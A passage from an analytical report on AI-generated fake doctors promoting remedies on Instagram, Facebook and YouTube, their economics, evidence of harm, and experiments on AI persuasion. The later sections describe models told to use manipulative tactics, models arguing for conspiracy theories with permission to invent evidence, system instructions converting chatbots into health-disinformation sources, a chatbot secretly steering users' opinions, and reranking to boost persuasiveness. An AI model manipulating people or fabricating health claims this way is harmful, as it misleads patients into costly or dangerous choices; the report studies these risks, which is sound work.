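| Facebook | 232 | 81.5 million | no total | – |

On Instagram, an account's follower count understates its audience. Maldita.es' *AI-generated Doctors are Selling you Unauthorised Products on Instagram* (2026) tracked 25 accounts, 96% of them less than a year old. In one video, a "doctor" called Huang claims that coconut water, olive oil and lemon juice can dissolve kidney stones in three days. That video has had more than 49 million views, about an eighth of the total for all 25 accounts. Instagram's recommendation system shows videos to people who have never heard of the account, and several of the accounts have more than 200 times as many views as followers. A new account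 can therefore find an audience within a few months if one video becomes popular.

Follower counts can also overstate the audience. The 232 Facebook accounts have an average of 351,000 followers each, but a video in which a "Dr Alejandro Gómez" claims that four fruits starve cancer cells had just over 19,000 views when Maldita.es' *From Doctors to Healers* (2026) examined it. Someone who follows ten of the pages is counted ten times in the combined 81.5 million, and some followers will have stopped using Facebook years ago. Only about 36% of the accounts post videos with AI-generated characters posing as doctors. Others feature characters such as grandparents and healers.

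View counts can overstate how many people watched. One person may watch 20 videos from the same channel, and a clip that starts playing as someone scrolls past may also count as a view. If the average viewer of the Instagram accounts watched ten of their videos, the 397 million views came from about 40 million people. The YouTube total covers every video on the 1,046 channels. There are more than 96,400, with an average of about 19,000 views each, and some will be harmless advice about sleep or walking.

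But a view count can also leave out the most harmful exposure. Maldita.es' *YouTube's fake doctors* (2026) describes a video by "Dr Richard Ben" whose thumbnail promises that all of a person's cancer can disappear in 24 hours, though the video itself gives tips on preventing cancer after 50. The video's count of more than 430,000 views excludes everyone who saw the thumbnail in a list of results and scrolled on, having seen only the false promise.

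The YouTube figures also help to separate AI's contribution from audiences that already existed. About 77% of the channels, 809 of them, opened between January 2025 and July 2026, and they have more than 13 million subscribers. The 237 older channels have up to 10.7 million, or about 45,000 each, compared with 16,000 for each new channel. The oldest opened in 2006, long before AI could generate a video of a doctor, so some of the older channels probably built their audience with other material and switched to AI later. Their subscribers are not evidence of uplift, but the new channels' subscribers might be, to the extent that the owners would have done nothing without AI.

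### How the videos make money

The simplest way for these channels to earn money is from the platform. Maldita.es' *100% of cancer will disappear in 24 hours* (2026) examined 20 YouTube channels that promise to cure cancer and used outside tools to check whether YouTube shared advertising revenue with them. It did with nine (45%). This revenue doesn't depend on viewers believing in the cure, because those who don't still watch the advertisements. Other channels ask for donations or sell memberships. One with over 1.6 million subscribers charges between €1.99 and €24.99 a month.

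The other way is to sell something. Of the 25 Instagram doctors, 64% sell products from their profile, mostly food supplements on Amazon. Almost all of the Amazon pages carry a notice that the product is not meant to treat or cure any disease. Making the medical claim in the avatar's video while disclaiming it on the shop page may make the seller harder to catch. Some Facebook accounts ask viewers to comment with a word such as "NATURAL" in return for an e-book. The comments give the seller a list of interested customers and make the platform more likely to show the video to more people.

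AI greatly changes how sellers in this business make the presenter and the video, and it can also write the e-book. It doesn't change Amazon's delivery, the price of an advertisement or the rules by which a platform recommends videos, but cheaper presenters let a seller try many of them. Maldita.es' *The coordinated network of 250 AI slop accounts on Instagram* (2026) describes accounts that seem to work from shared templates. More than half have changed their name at least once, and one has done so eleven times. Daniel Fernández-Viagas, a cybersecurity expert who helped with the investigation, thinks the operators are testing which niches sell. Another Instagram account began with a talking lemon in a white coat, then switched to an Asian-looking doctor, and now features an African American "Dr. Marlon Campbell", who promotes food supplements.

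Suppose one character in 40 catches on and earns $2,000 over a few months. If an actor costs $500 per character, the seller spends $20,000 to find the successful one, so nobody would try it. If AI costs $10 per character, the search costs $400 and the business makes a profit. The uplift comes from making the search affordable.

Many of the 250 network accounts use characters who aren't doctors, mostly country elders, holistic therapists, shamans and monks. Of the accounts, 56% sell supplements. AI can imitate other kinds of authority besides medical authority, and some customers prefer an Amish herbalist because they distrust doctors.

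A seller who buys advertisements, by contrast, can keep running them only while sales cover their cost. Suppose he pays $1,000 for 100,000 views and makes $30 on each jar. If one viewer in 4,000 buys, he sells 25 jars, makes $750 and loses $250, so he stops advertising. If an AI-generated doctor raises sales to one in 2,500, he sells 40 jars, makes $1,200 and comes out $200 ahead, so he can buy more advertisements. A modest gain in persuasion turns into a large gain in reach when it makes the advertisement profitable. Sellers presumably know their sales rates, but nobody has published the figures that would show whether AI-generated doctors have this effect.

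### Fake endorsements before AI

Fake medical endorsements are older than AI. In the 1940s, the makers of Camel cigarettes advertised that more doctors smoked Camels than any other brand, with pictures of friendly men in white coats. In 2011, the US Federal Trade Commission sued the operators of ten fake news sites that promoted acai berry diet pills. Real doctors have also sold false cures. A 2024 study at City St George's, University of London, found 163 TikTok videos with fake cancer cures, some of which featured contrarian doctors who supported the idea that governments hide miracle cures.

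Advertisers also sell dubious remedies on a very large scale without AI-generated doctors. Reset Tech, a policy non-profit, found more than 350,000 Facebook advertisements for 390 unregulated health products aimed at users in the European Union between 2023 and 2026, or about 900 per product. The Star's *Facebook has a health scam problem* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes one in German that promised diabetes would disappear in two days and quoted a customer who had supposedly given up metformin, a testimonial anyone could write without AI. The advertisement also claimed that doctors had been hiding the cure, so it attacked the authority that an AI-generated doctor imitates.

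Reset Tech found that the advertisements had reached 878 million EU users, nearly twice the population of the EU. The groups they targeted must have overlapped heavily, so the total is a poor measure of how many people saw one. About a third of the advertisements were still online when Reset Tech published its report. Meta often removed single advertisements but left the account in place, and a researcher says the networks launched a hundred new advertisements the next day. AI probably helps them do this, because a new face and script make each advertisement harder to match with the one Meta removed.

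The products, the shops and the promises all existed before AI-generated doctors, and it is unclear how much of the trade is new. A count of fake doctors on social media from, say, 2019 would help to measure this, but there doesn't seem to be one. Maldita.es searched only for AI accounts, so its totals can't be used to tell whether their viewers would otherwise have watched a human selling turmeric capsules.

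The clearest change is that more sellers can afford a fake doctor, and in more languages. The YouTube channels post in 33 languages, and Polskie Radio's *AI ‘doctors’ push cancer cures, anti-vaccine claims to older Poles, researchers warn* (2026) reports 20 channels in Polish, several less than three months old. A seller in another country would have struggled to find a Polish-speaking actor for a product that earns a few hundred euros. Impersonating a living doctor on video is also new in practice, since before AI it took a lookalike or a skilled editor. John Cormack, a retired doctor who worked on *The BMJ*'s investigation, pointed out that making such videos costs far less than developing a product and bringing it to market. That was also true of older fakes, so the incentive isn't new, but the fakes have become cheaper and better.

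### Evidence of harm

Reports of harm offer three levels of evidence. An anecdote describes what happened to one person. A count gives the number of accounts, calls or complaints. A causal estimate compares what people did with what they would have done if they hadn't seen the video. For example, the study of Tylenol orders used women who were not pregnant as a comparison group.

Most of the evidence about patients is anecdotal. Beth Holland, who has lipedema, a painful build-up of fat, saw a Facebook advertisement in which a deepfake of her own doctor recommended a cream. She paid $300 for it, and SmarterArticles reports that it did nothing and that her card company refunded her. This is the most complete case because it links a particular fake to a particular purchase. It is strong evidence that a deepfake can cause a sale, but not of how often that happens. The harm in this case was financial,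 and the refund repaired it.

Shaw's case comes closest to medical harm. The Baker Institute took dozens of calls after the fake interview, and a good number of his patients had seen it. That is a small number of calls, and it measures worry and exposure. A patient who phones to ask about metformin has probably not stopped taking it, or has at least given the institute a chance to explain. Patients who stopped without asking would not have phoned. There is no published figure for how many did, and none of the reported cases establishes that a patient was physically harmed.

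Warnings from doctors and hospitals mostly describe the risk of harm. Divya Perumal, an eye surgeon in New Zealand, found out in May 2026 that a fake interview showed her promoting a cure for glaucoma, cataracts and dementia. A stranger who had seen it warned her. Glaucoma destroys sight permanently, and patients must use eye drops for years while they feel nothing wrong, so a patient who gives up the drops for supplements may go blind. Perumal explains how harm could occur but doesn't report that it did. In Belgium, the university hospital UZ Gent warned the public about fake videos of its doctors, and CaraComp's *That Doctor Selling You a Miracle Pill Online?* (2026) reports that one was believed by a doctor's own relative, who, unlike a stranger, knew how the doctor really looked and sounded.

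Viewers' comments are a larger sample. The 20 cancer videos that Maldita.es reported to YouTube had 1.7 million views and 4,275 comments, many from patients or their relatives. Almost all of the commenters seemed to believe they were writing to a real doctor. But only about one view in 400 led to a comment, and people who recognised the fake had little reason to write one. Operators can also plant comments, much as two sales sites in the Instagram network carried the same glowing review from a "María R." The comments are good evidence that a few thousand people, some of them ill, believed the doctors were real, but they don't show what the other 99% of viewers thought or what any of the commenters did next.

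The American Medical Association (AMA) proposed a framework in April 2026 that would make deceptive impersonation of doctors illegal, and its chief executive, John Whyte, calls the fakes a public health and safety crisis. In Axios' *Doctors' growing AI deepfakes problem* (2026), Whyte suggests that cases are probably more common than reports imply because victims are embarrassed, and he is likely right. But the AMA also has its members to protect, and Whyte is concerned that patients might sue the real doctor over a fake one's advice. The impersonated doctors are victims too, and a fake can damage a doctor's reputation even if no patient takes what it recommends.

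There don't seem to be any complaint or loss figures from regulators that single out AI-generated doctors. Such figures would capture money lost on purchases better than harm to health. A customer may complain about a $300 cream that didn't work, but someone who drank lemon juice for a kidney stone and recovered, as many people do without treatment, will credit "Dr" Huang. Someone whose cancer spread while they spent four months treating it with fruit might never connect this with the video.

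There is no causal estimate of the videos' effect, and view counts can't substitute for one. If one in 100,000 views of the YouTube channels led somebody to stop a medicine, 18,400 people would have done so. At one in 10 million, it would be 184. No published research rules out either number. The audience's age may raise the true figure, because many of the channels target older people, who are more likely to be taking drugs for blood pressure or diabetes and so have more to lose from advice to stop. Sumter, in *This is Medical Advice*, monitored a network of 150 channels aimed at older people.

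The most systematic attempt to grade harm covers all subjects, not just health. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) studied 112 fact-checks that Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026 on content with a possible AI element. For each, they asked whether the claim was seriously misleading, whether enough people believed it, and whether those people had the means and motive to act on it. They found substantial potential for harm in 46 cases, across eight fields including individual and public health. The other 66 had little or none, in 24 cases because too few people believed the claim.

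This count of expert judgements about what could happen is stronger evidence than an anecdote but much weaker than a causal estimate. The link to AI is also uncertain, since the fact-checkers were sure that AI had played a part in only 33 of the 112 cases. They mostly chose stories in the news, and politics appeared in 63% of the sample. They would rarely notice a man selling a few hundred jars of fake diabetes powder a month, even though his customers have the means and motive to act on what they believe.

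## Persuasion in conversation with an AI

The writer of a leaflet has to guess what readers worry about. A mother who is putting off the HPV vaccine because her niece fainted after the injection may get a leaflet about infertility, with no way to ask questions. A chatbot can answer her question about fainting and any that follow. Campaigns have always had some people who could do this, such as volunteers at a stall or sellers on the phone, but never many. A worker who earns $5 an hour and spends ten minutes on each conversation costs 83 cents per conversation. A language model can hold thousands of conversations at once for a few cents each.

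The formula for a campaign's impact counts a conversation as a view with an unusually strong effect. The share of that effect that counts as AI uplift depends on what the campaign would otherwise have shown the same person.

### Conversations and single messages

The largest experiments on persuasion in conversation with an AI are about politics. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Some participants instead read a 200-word message by the same model. The messages moved opinion by about 7 percentage points and the conversations by about 10. Conversations were 41% more persuasive than messages for GPT-4o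 and 52% more persuasive for GPT-4.5. When the researchers contacted the GPT-4o group again a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, found a smaller gap. They recruited Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, asked them to describe it and give their reasons, and had GPT-5.2 argue against it. On a 100-point scale, belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, 11.8 after one written reply, and 1.4 among people who chatted about something unrelated. The researchers estimate that the single reply had 79% of the conversation's effect, with a range from 58% to just over 100%.

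The difference is likely because the single reply addressed reasons the reader had just typed out. If so, a campaign could get most of the benefit without a long conversation, for example by having a model reply once to each worried comment under a video. Knowing who the person is seems to matter much less. When Hackenburg's team gave some models information about the participant, such as age, gender and political party, the effect rose by only 0.43 points on average. A campaign would gain little from buying personal data if people will tell the chatbot what bothers them.

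### The supplement experiment

Neither of these studies compares a chatbot with the kind of material a remedy seller already uses. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to doing so. The Google DeepMind researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, in experiments on public policy, finance and health. The health experiment had 3,189 participants.

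Each of them chose a problem (sleep, digestion or inflammation) and read short descriptions of two supplements for it, both of which the researchers had invented. One always worked faster but had more side effects or less certain ones. One sleeping tablet, for instance, worked within 20 minutes but left 30% of users groggy the next morning, while the other took over an hour and left them clear-headed. Participants marked their preference on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then promoted one of the two supplements in one of three ways:

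- A third of participants turned over cards with reviews that supposedly came from a focus group. Three praised the promoted supplement and three criticised the other.
- A third talked to the model for at least five exchanges. It had a hidden goal of promoting one supplement, and instructions not to invent information or deceive.
- A third talked to the model after the researchers had told it to use manipulative tactics, such as false promises, false urgency, and appeals to fear and guilt.

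Participants then marked their preference again. A preference counted as flipped if someone who had favoured the other supplement crossed the midpoint to the promoted one. It counted as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already leaned towards the promoted supplement moved at least half the remaining distance to that supplement's end of the scale. Finally, participants could give up part of their bonus payment for a trial of the supplement they had chosen, and could ask to consult a health adviser about it.

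The table gives the share of participants with each outcome, followed in brackets by the odds ratio against the cards and its 95% confidence interval. The odds are the number of people with the outcome divided by the number without it. An odds ratio of 1 means the model did as well as the cards.

| Outcome | Cards | Model with the goal only | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference flipped | 46.3% | 40.7% (0.79; 0.62–1.02) | 55.1% (1.42; 1.11–1.82) |
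| Preference strengthened | 57.7% | 50.0% (0.73; 0.58–0.93) | 58.7% (1.04; 0.82–1.32) |
| Gave up money for a trial | 9.7% | 9.9% (1.02; 0.77–1.36) | 11.0% (1.16; 0.87–1.53) |
| Asked to consult an adviser | 20.4% | 21.1% (1.05; 0.85–1.29) | 21.4% (1.07; 0.87–1.32) |

Because the cards promoted the same supplement as the model, the gap between their results directly measures the model's uplift over ordinary material. The manipulative model flipped 55 of every 100 people who had preferred the other product, and the cards flipped 46, an uplift of about 9 people in 100. The manipulative model was no better than the cards at strengthening existing preferences. The model given only the goal was worse than the cards at strengthening preferences. It also flipped fewer people than the cards, though that difference was not significant.

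None of the differences in the two behavioural measures was significant, but this doesn't rule out an effect on behaviour. The interval for giving up money runs from 0.87 to 1.53, so the true share of people who would do so after talking to the manipulative model could be between about 8.5% and 14%, compared with 9.7% for the cards. An increase to 14% would be valuable to a seller. The finance experiment used the same kind of measure, and 62% of people staked a bonus on an investment after talking to the manipulative model, compared with 52% after reading cards, a difference the researchers could easily detect.

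The model had its smallest advantage over the cards in health, partly because the cards worked so well there. They flipped 46% of preferences in the health experiment, compared with 35% in finance and 31% in public policy. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the customer reviews on the health cards appealed more than the analyst quotes on the finance cards. Remedy sellers have long relied on testimonials, so a strong set of reviews is the right baseline for measuring an AI's persuasiveness.

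Participants also disliked the health chatbot. They rated the goal-only version 2.78 out of 5 for being knowledgeable, compared with 4.06 in finance and 4.32 in policy, and found it repetitive. The researchers think Gemini's safeguards on health topics may have made it stick closely to the information it had. It also had very little information, because the supplement was fictional and had no trials. A seller who used a model with weaker safeguards and told it to make up trials might do better than the table suggests.

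The choice was easy to influence, though, because people had no attachment to either product and little at stake. Persuading someone to swap one unknown sleeping tablet for another is weak evidence that they could be persuaded to stop taking metformin. Results also varied by country. Participants in India were more likely than British or American ones to commit money or ask for advice, even though their preferences strengthened less often, so experiments in rich English-speaking countries may not reliably predict the effects of campaigns elsewhere.

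### Arguing for conspiracy theories

A group that had earlier used chatbots to talk people out of conspiracy theories tested whether the same method would talk people into them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true on a 100-point scale. Only those who answered between 25 and 75 took part. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a model that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. The conversations typically lasted five to ten minutes, and participants sent four or five messages.

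The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points among people who heard the case for the theory and fell by 12.1 among those who heard the case against. The effects were about the same size, so the truth had no clear advantage on average. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o and got nearly the same results (up 11.9, down 12.9), because even with its safeguards the model argued for the theory in 97% of cases.

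In the first experiment, large changes of belief were more often towards the truth, which the averages don't show. Of the people who heard the case against a theory, 16% moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Large changes of belief are the most likely to alter what someone does.

The fourth experiment compared four newer models, all with their makers' normal safeguards and with permission in the prompt to invent evidence.

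| Model | Argued for the theory when told to | Supporting claims rated false | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

Three of the four models moved people further towards a theory than GPT-4o had. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, so people who talked to it ended up less convinced. A company can therefore build a capable model that mostly won't promote such theories, though a campaign can use another model.

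The experiments don't show how long the new beliefs would have lasted. For ethical reasons, the researchers corrected everyone they had misled before the session ended. They told participants that the AI might have used false information, and then a new instance of GPT-4o rebutted the false claims from the earlier conversation. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. One participant in the second experiment was 49% sure at the start that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, 99% sure after GPT-4o argued for it, and 10% sure after the correction.

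The correction worked, but it came within minutes and dealt with each claim in turn, which rarely happens for a campaign's victims. A parent persuaded by an anti-vaccine chatbot will probably see no correction, or only a general one weeks later. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, also found that corrective conversations don't teach people to spot the next falsehood. Over a month, 67 participants judged whether news items were real with an AI's help and then without it. The AI improved their accuracy by 21% while they used it, but by the fourth week their unaided accuracy had fallen by 15.3%. The sample is small, but the result gives no reason to expect one successful correction to protect people for long.

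In Costello and colleagues' fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. The proportion who would publicly support the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after they heard the case against it. It rose by less than 9 points after they heard the case for it from Claude or Grok, and that increase was not quite significant. People may hesitate to repeat in public something they have only half accepted in private. This is encouraging because the people a campaign's chatbot persuades may not do much to recruit others.

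Participants chose their own theories, including the Moon landing hoax, the 9/11 attacks and a laboratory origin for COVID-19, so the average effects are not specific to health claims. The experiments also had no comparison with a human or a web page, so they measure what the models can do, not their uplift over those alternatives. They are most relevant to people who have heard a health claim and are unsure whether to believe it, such as an undecided parent or a patient who has just seen a video about fenbendazole.

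### Facts, true and false

The researchers behind these studies agree that the models persuade by offering many facts. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave their models one of eight strategies, including telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, and asking about the listener's views before arguing. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made fewer than 10 such claims per conversation by default, but more than 25 when told to use information, which few people could do from memory.

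*Just the Facts* changed one feature of a persuasive conversation at a time. An ordinary conversation with GPT-4 lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by 10.9 points in the first experiment. When told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, the model used analogies, stories and emotional appeals, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. Telling it to be brief halved the number of words without weakening the effect. Telling participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, or presenting the conversation as a debate, made no significant difference either, though the experiment was too small to detect anything but a large one.

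Models that used more facts also made more errors. When Hackenburg's team told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved opinion by 15.9 points, but almost 30% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

The errors don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told Llama 3.1, a large open model, to use fabricated information, it was 0.73 points less persuasive than when they told it to use information, but the difference was not significant. This test is weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. However, across all conditions, models that made more false claims were also no more persuasive after the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

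The conspiracy experiments seem to contradict this. In the third one, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its effect when arguing for a theory fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while its effect when arguing against one hardly changed. Part of the fall came from the 15% of conversations in which the model started to lay out the facts and ended up not arguing for the theory. The rest came from weaker arguments.

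The two results are consistent if lying helps only when true facts are scarce. On most political issues, both sides have plenty of real evidence, so inventing more adds nothing. Someone arguing that the Moon landing was a hoax has very little real evidence and loses most of their case if they have to be honest.

False health claims fall at different points between these two. An anti-vaccine chatbot can draw on many alarming facts, such as lists of side effects, people who fell ill shortly after an injection, and vaccines that manufacturers withdrew. It could pick whichever one matches the parent's worry and never state a falsehood. In the first two conspiracy experiments, the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory still raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points. The *Chicago Tribune* headline about the doctor who died after a vaccination also misled people without stating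 a falsehood, and a chatbot could produce similar messages on demand.

The seller of a mushroom powder for diabetes has much less evidence to cite, perhaps a laboratory study or two. They would need the model to invent trials and recovered patients, which current models do fluently, and few buyers would stop mid-chat to check them. A rule that models must tell the truth would therefore hinder the powder seller more than the anti-vaccine group. In both cases, the false or misleading claims appear in a private conversation, so fact-checkers cannot flag them and Community Notes cannot be attached to them.

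Campaigns don't need the best model. Hackenburg's team raised the persuasive effect of a Llama model small enough to run on a good laptop from about 6 points to 9. They did this by generating at least 12 replies at each turn and choosing the one that a second model predicted would persuade most. That made the small model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training the second model took 56,283 conversations with opinions measured before and after. A government could pay for those, but someone selling a powder would have to wait for someone else to publish such a model.

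### Chatbots configured to give false health advice

A campaign that builds its own chatbot can set instructions that the model follows in every conversation. *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion* (Modi, Menz and colleagues, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2025) tested whether five models would give false health answers under such instructions. Of the 100 answers, 88 were health disinformation. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and Grok Beta gave false answers every time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 8 of 20. The answers included claims that vaccines cause autism, that HIV spreads through the air, that garlic can replace antibiotics and that 5G causes infertility.

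The researchers also searched OpenAI's GPT Store, where anyone can publish a customised version of ChatGPT, for chatbots that already behaved this way. The ones they tested gave health disinformation 97% of the time, according to *AI chatbot safeguards fail to stop health disinformation* in RT, a magazine for respiratory therapists. How many people had used those chatbots matters more than how often they were wrong, because a chatbot with a handful of users would have no measurable effect on anyone's health.

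These results cover only the production of disinformation, the first step of a campaign, and don't show whether people would read or believe it. The models are also about two years old. In the later test by Modi and colleagues, the ChatGPT and Claude consumer apps refused every request for disinformation. But a campaign would more likely use the access that companies sell to developers, which would let it write the model's standing instructions itself. Claude Opus 4.6's 97% compliance in the conspiracy experiments, which used developer access, suggests that refusals in an app are a poor guide to what a campaign could build.

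### Vaccine chatbots and public health leaflets

The best evidence on what conversation adds to health persuasion comes from trials of chatbots that encourage vaccination. Unlike the conspiracy experiments, these trials compare the chatbot with good existing material.

Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, recruited 1,297 parents in the US, the UK and Canada whose children had not had the HPV vaccine, or who weren't sure if they had. At the start, the parents put their chance of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100 on average. The researchers randomly assigned them to see nothing, or to spend at least three minutes either reading their government's leaflet or talking to GPT-4o. The researchers also gave the model each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. One version of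 the model wrote in its usual long style and the other kept to three sentences per message.

| Change in intention, compared with seeing nothing | Immediately | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|
| Government leaflet | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Chatbot, usual style | 0.48 | No significant effect |
| Chatbot, short messages | 0.33 | No significant effect |

The figures are in standard deviations, so 0.53 is a rise of about half the typical spread in parents' answers. The leaflet did at least as well as either chatbot immediately afterward, and only the leaflet had a detectable effect six weeks later. Parents spent about 70 seconds longer with the usual-style chatbot than with the leaflet, for no extra benefit. None of the three raised the number of parents who said their child had been vaccinated. The trial fell somewhat short of its planned size, so it could have missed a small effect on vaccination.

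By this measure, the uplift of a chatbot over a well-made leaflet was zero or slightly negative. Two other trials had better results for chatbots, but much of the difference comes from their designs. Sehgal and colleagues describe an American trial in which a GPT-4 chatbot raised parents' intentions more than an official brochure did. But parents spent much longer with the chatbot, and the researchers measured intentions in the same session. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in China that gave parents of middle-school girls access to a chatbot for two weeks. Those parents were substantially more likely to book or get the vaccine than parents who received nothing. Few studies in this field have achieved a change in behaviour, but without a comparison group that received other material, the trial can't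 show whether two weeks of leaflets and reminders would have done as well.

These trials tested honest chatbots. A campaign against vaccines has one advantage over them, because a parent who decides against the HPV vaccine doesn't have to do anything, while one who decides in favour still has to book an appointment and take the child to it. Sehgal and colleagues think this extra effort is one reason intentions didn't turn into vaccinations. They also mention a trial in which a chatbot made people more willing to do a home stool test for bowel cancer but no more willing to have a colonoscopy. If conversations mostly change easy decisions, they would be more likely to persuade someone to skip a jab or buy a jar of capsules than to endure months of chemotherapy.

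### Finding people willing to talk

In all of these experiments except the Chinese trial, researchers recruited participants, usually for pay, and showed them the persuasive message. Hackenburg's participants could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but they stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes, which suggests people find these conversations fairly engaging. However, they had already set the time aside, and the next thing on their screen was another survey rather than posts from their friends. Hackenburg and colleagues call this a critical bottleneck for real campaigns, because nobody knows how many people would argue at length with a chatbot without being asked to.

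Even paid participants sometimes drop out. In the HPV trial, 72 of the 648 parents assigned to a chatbot (about 11%) started the session but never finished the conversation and the question after it. Of the 325 assigned to the leaflet, 9 (about 3%) dropped out at that stage. Parents who left the trial early were slightly more hesitant about vaccines than those who stayed.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) is the best test of what happens when the topic has to come up by itself. The researchers built a chatbot platform and recruited 3,160 people to use it. After giving people four weeks to get used to it, the researchers secretly told the chatbot of a randomly chosen group to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. It was told to do this only when the subject could come up without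 arousing suspicion, for example in a conversation about the economy. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. At the end of the study, a single open argument with a chatbot moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much, among people whose chatbot had behaved normally until then.

The secret chatbot had little effect because people rarely chat about basic income, so it seldom had a chance to argue its case. People often ask chatbots about rashes, diets and their children's fevers, so a health campaign would have more chances to persuade them. The man who replaced his salt with sodium bromide raised the subject himself. A campaign with its own widely used chatbot could probably do better than 0.034. Getting one would be hard, since people take their questions to ChatGPT and Gemini, which remedy sellers don't control.

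A seller is more likely to add a chatbot to something people already watch. On the Facebook accounts that offer an e-book to anyone who comments, a chatbot could send the e-book and start a conversation. Suppose the earlier campaign against a vaccine, with its million views a month and 100 people persuaded, adds a link to a chatbot. If one viewer in 1,000 starts a conversation and the chatbot talks one in ten of those people out of the vaccine, which is probably generous, it persuades another 100 people, doubling the campaign's effect. If one viewer in 20,000 starts a conversation, it persuades five.

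The people who click will also be mostly those who already agree. In the supplement experiment, the manipulative model beat the cards at flipping people who preferred the other product but did no better at strengthening existing preferences. A chatbot that talks mainly to sympathisers would mostly be strengthening existing preferences, where AI showed no advantage. But the people who click may be easier to influence, because someone who chooses to ask an AI-generated doctor for advice probably trusts AI. Across the four conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their minds more, in either direction, while frequent users changed theirs less.

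Warning people about AI persuasion may reduce its effect a little. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning reduced how much people's attitudes changed in a conversation. In *Just the Facts*, the effect was 9.1 points among people told that the AI would try to change their minds and 10.9 points among those not told, a difference that could easily be chance but is also consistent with a small reduction. Misinformation campaigns have no reason to give such a warning, and someone talking to a remedy seller's chatbot may believe they are talking to a nurse.

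A seller also doesn't need many conversations to do harm. Suppose 200 customers a month ask his chatbot whether they can take the mushroom powder with their diabetes tablets, and it tells them they won't need the tablets any more. A leaflet could make the same claim, but it couldn't answer a customer who replied that her doctor disagreed. If one in 20 stopped taking the tablets, that would be ten people a month, too few for a survey of the general public to detect.

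## Whether the supply of misinformation was ever the limit

A remedy seller's chatbot can only harm people who come to it with a question. The demand-side view extends this reasoning to all misinformation, holding that how much people consume depends on demand rather than supply. If that is right, AI could produce ten times as many false health posts and the public would still read about as many as before. In the formula for a campaign's impact, the number of items would rise tenfold and views per item would fall by about 90%.

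### The demand-side argument

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that extra supply raises consumption only if misinformation is scarce or if people want more of it than they can find. They think neither is true, for four reasons:

- Misinformation is already abundant. It costs almost nothing to make and rarely sits behind a paywall, and a great many posts go unnoticed.
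- Most people see very little of it. A small, very active group does most of the consuming.
- The people in that group already hold matching views. They tend to distrust institutions or to be strong partisans, and they seek out material that anyone else could find just as easily.
- Attention is finite. AI gives people no more hours in the day and no greater appetite for misinformation, so new false posts mostly compete with old ones.

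They apply the same reasoning to quality. Photoshop already let people make convincing fakes, and most of the public would never see a better one. They add that because reliable content is so much more common than misinformation, AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to tip the balance. This is a fair point about what the average person reads, but it doesn't measure harm to health. A man with diabetes who watches fifty accurate videos can still be harmed by one that persuades him to stop taking metformin.

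Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, updated the argument after the 2024 elections and concluded that AI mattered much less than politicians' willingness to lie. They argue that the main bottleneck is attention, because a false post has no effect until somebody looks at it, and they stress how hard it is to persuade the people who do look. In one experiment they cite, 1.7 million voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect.

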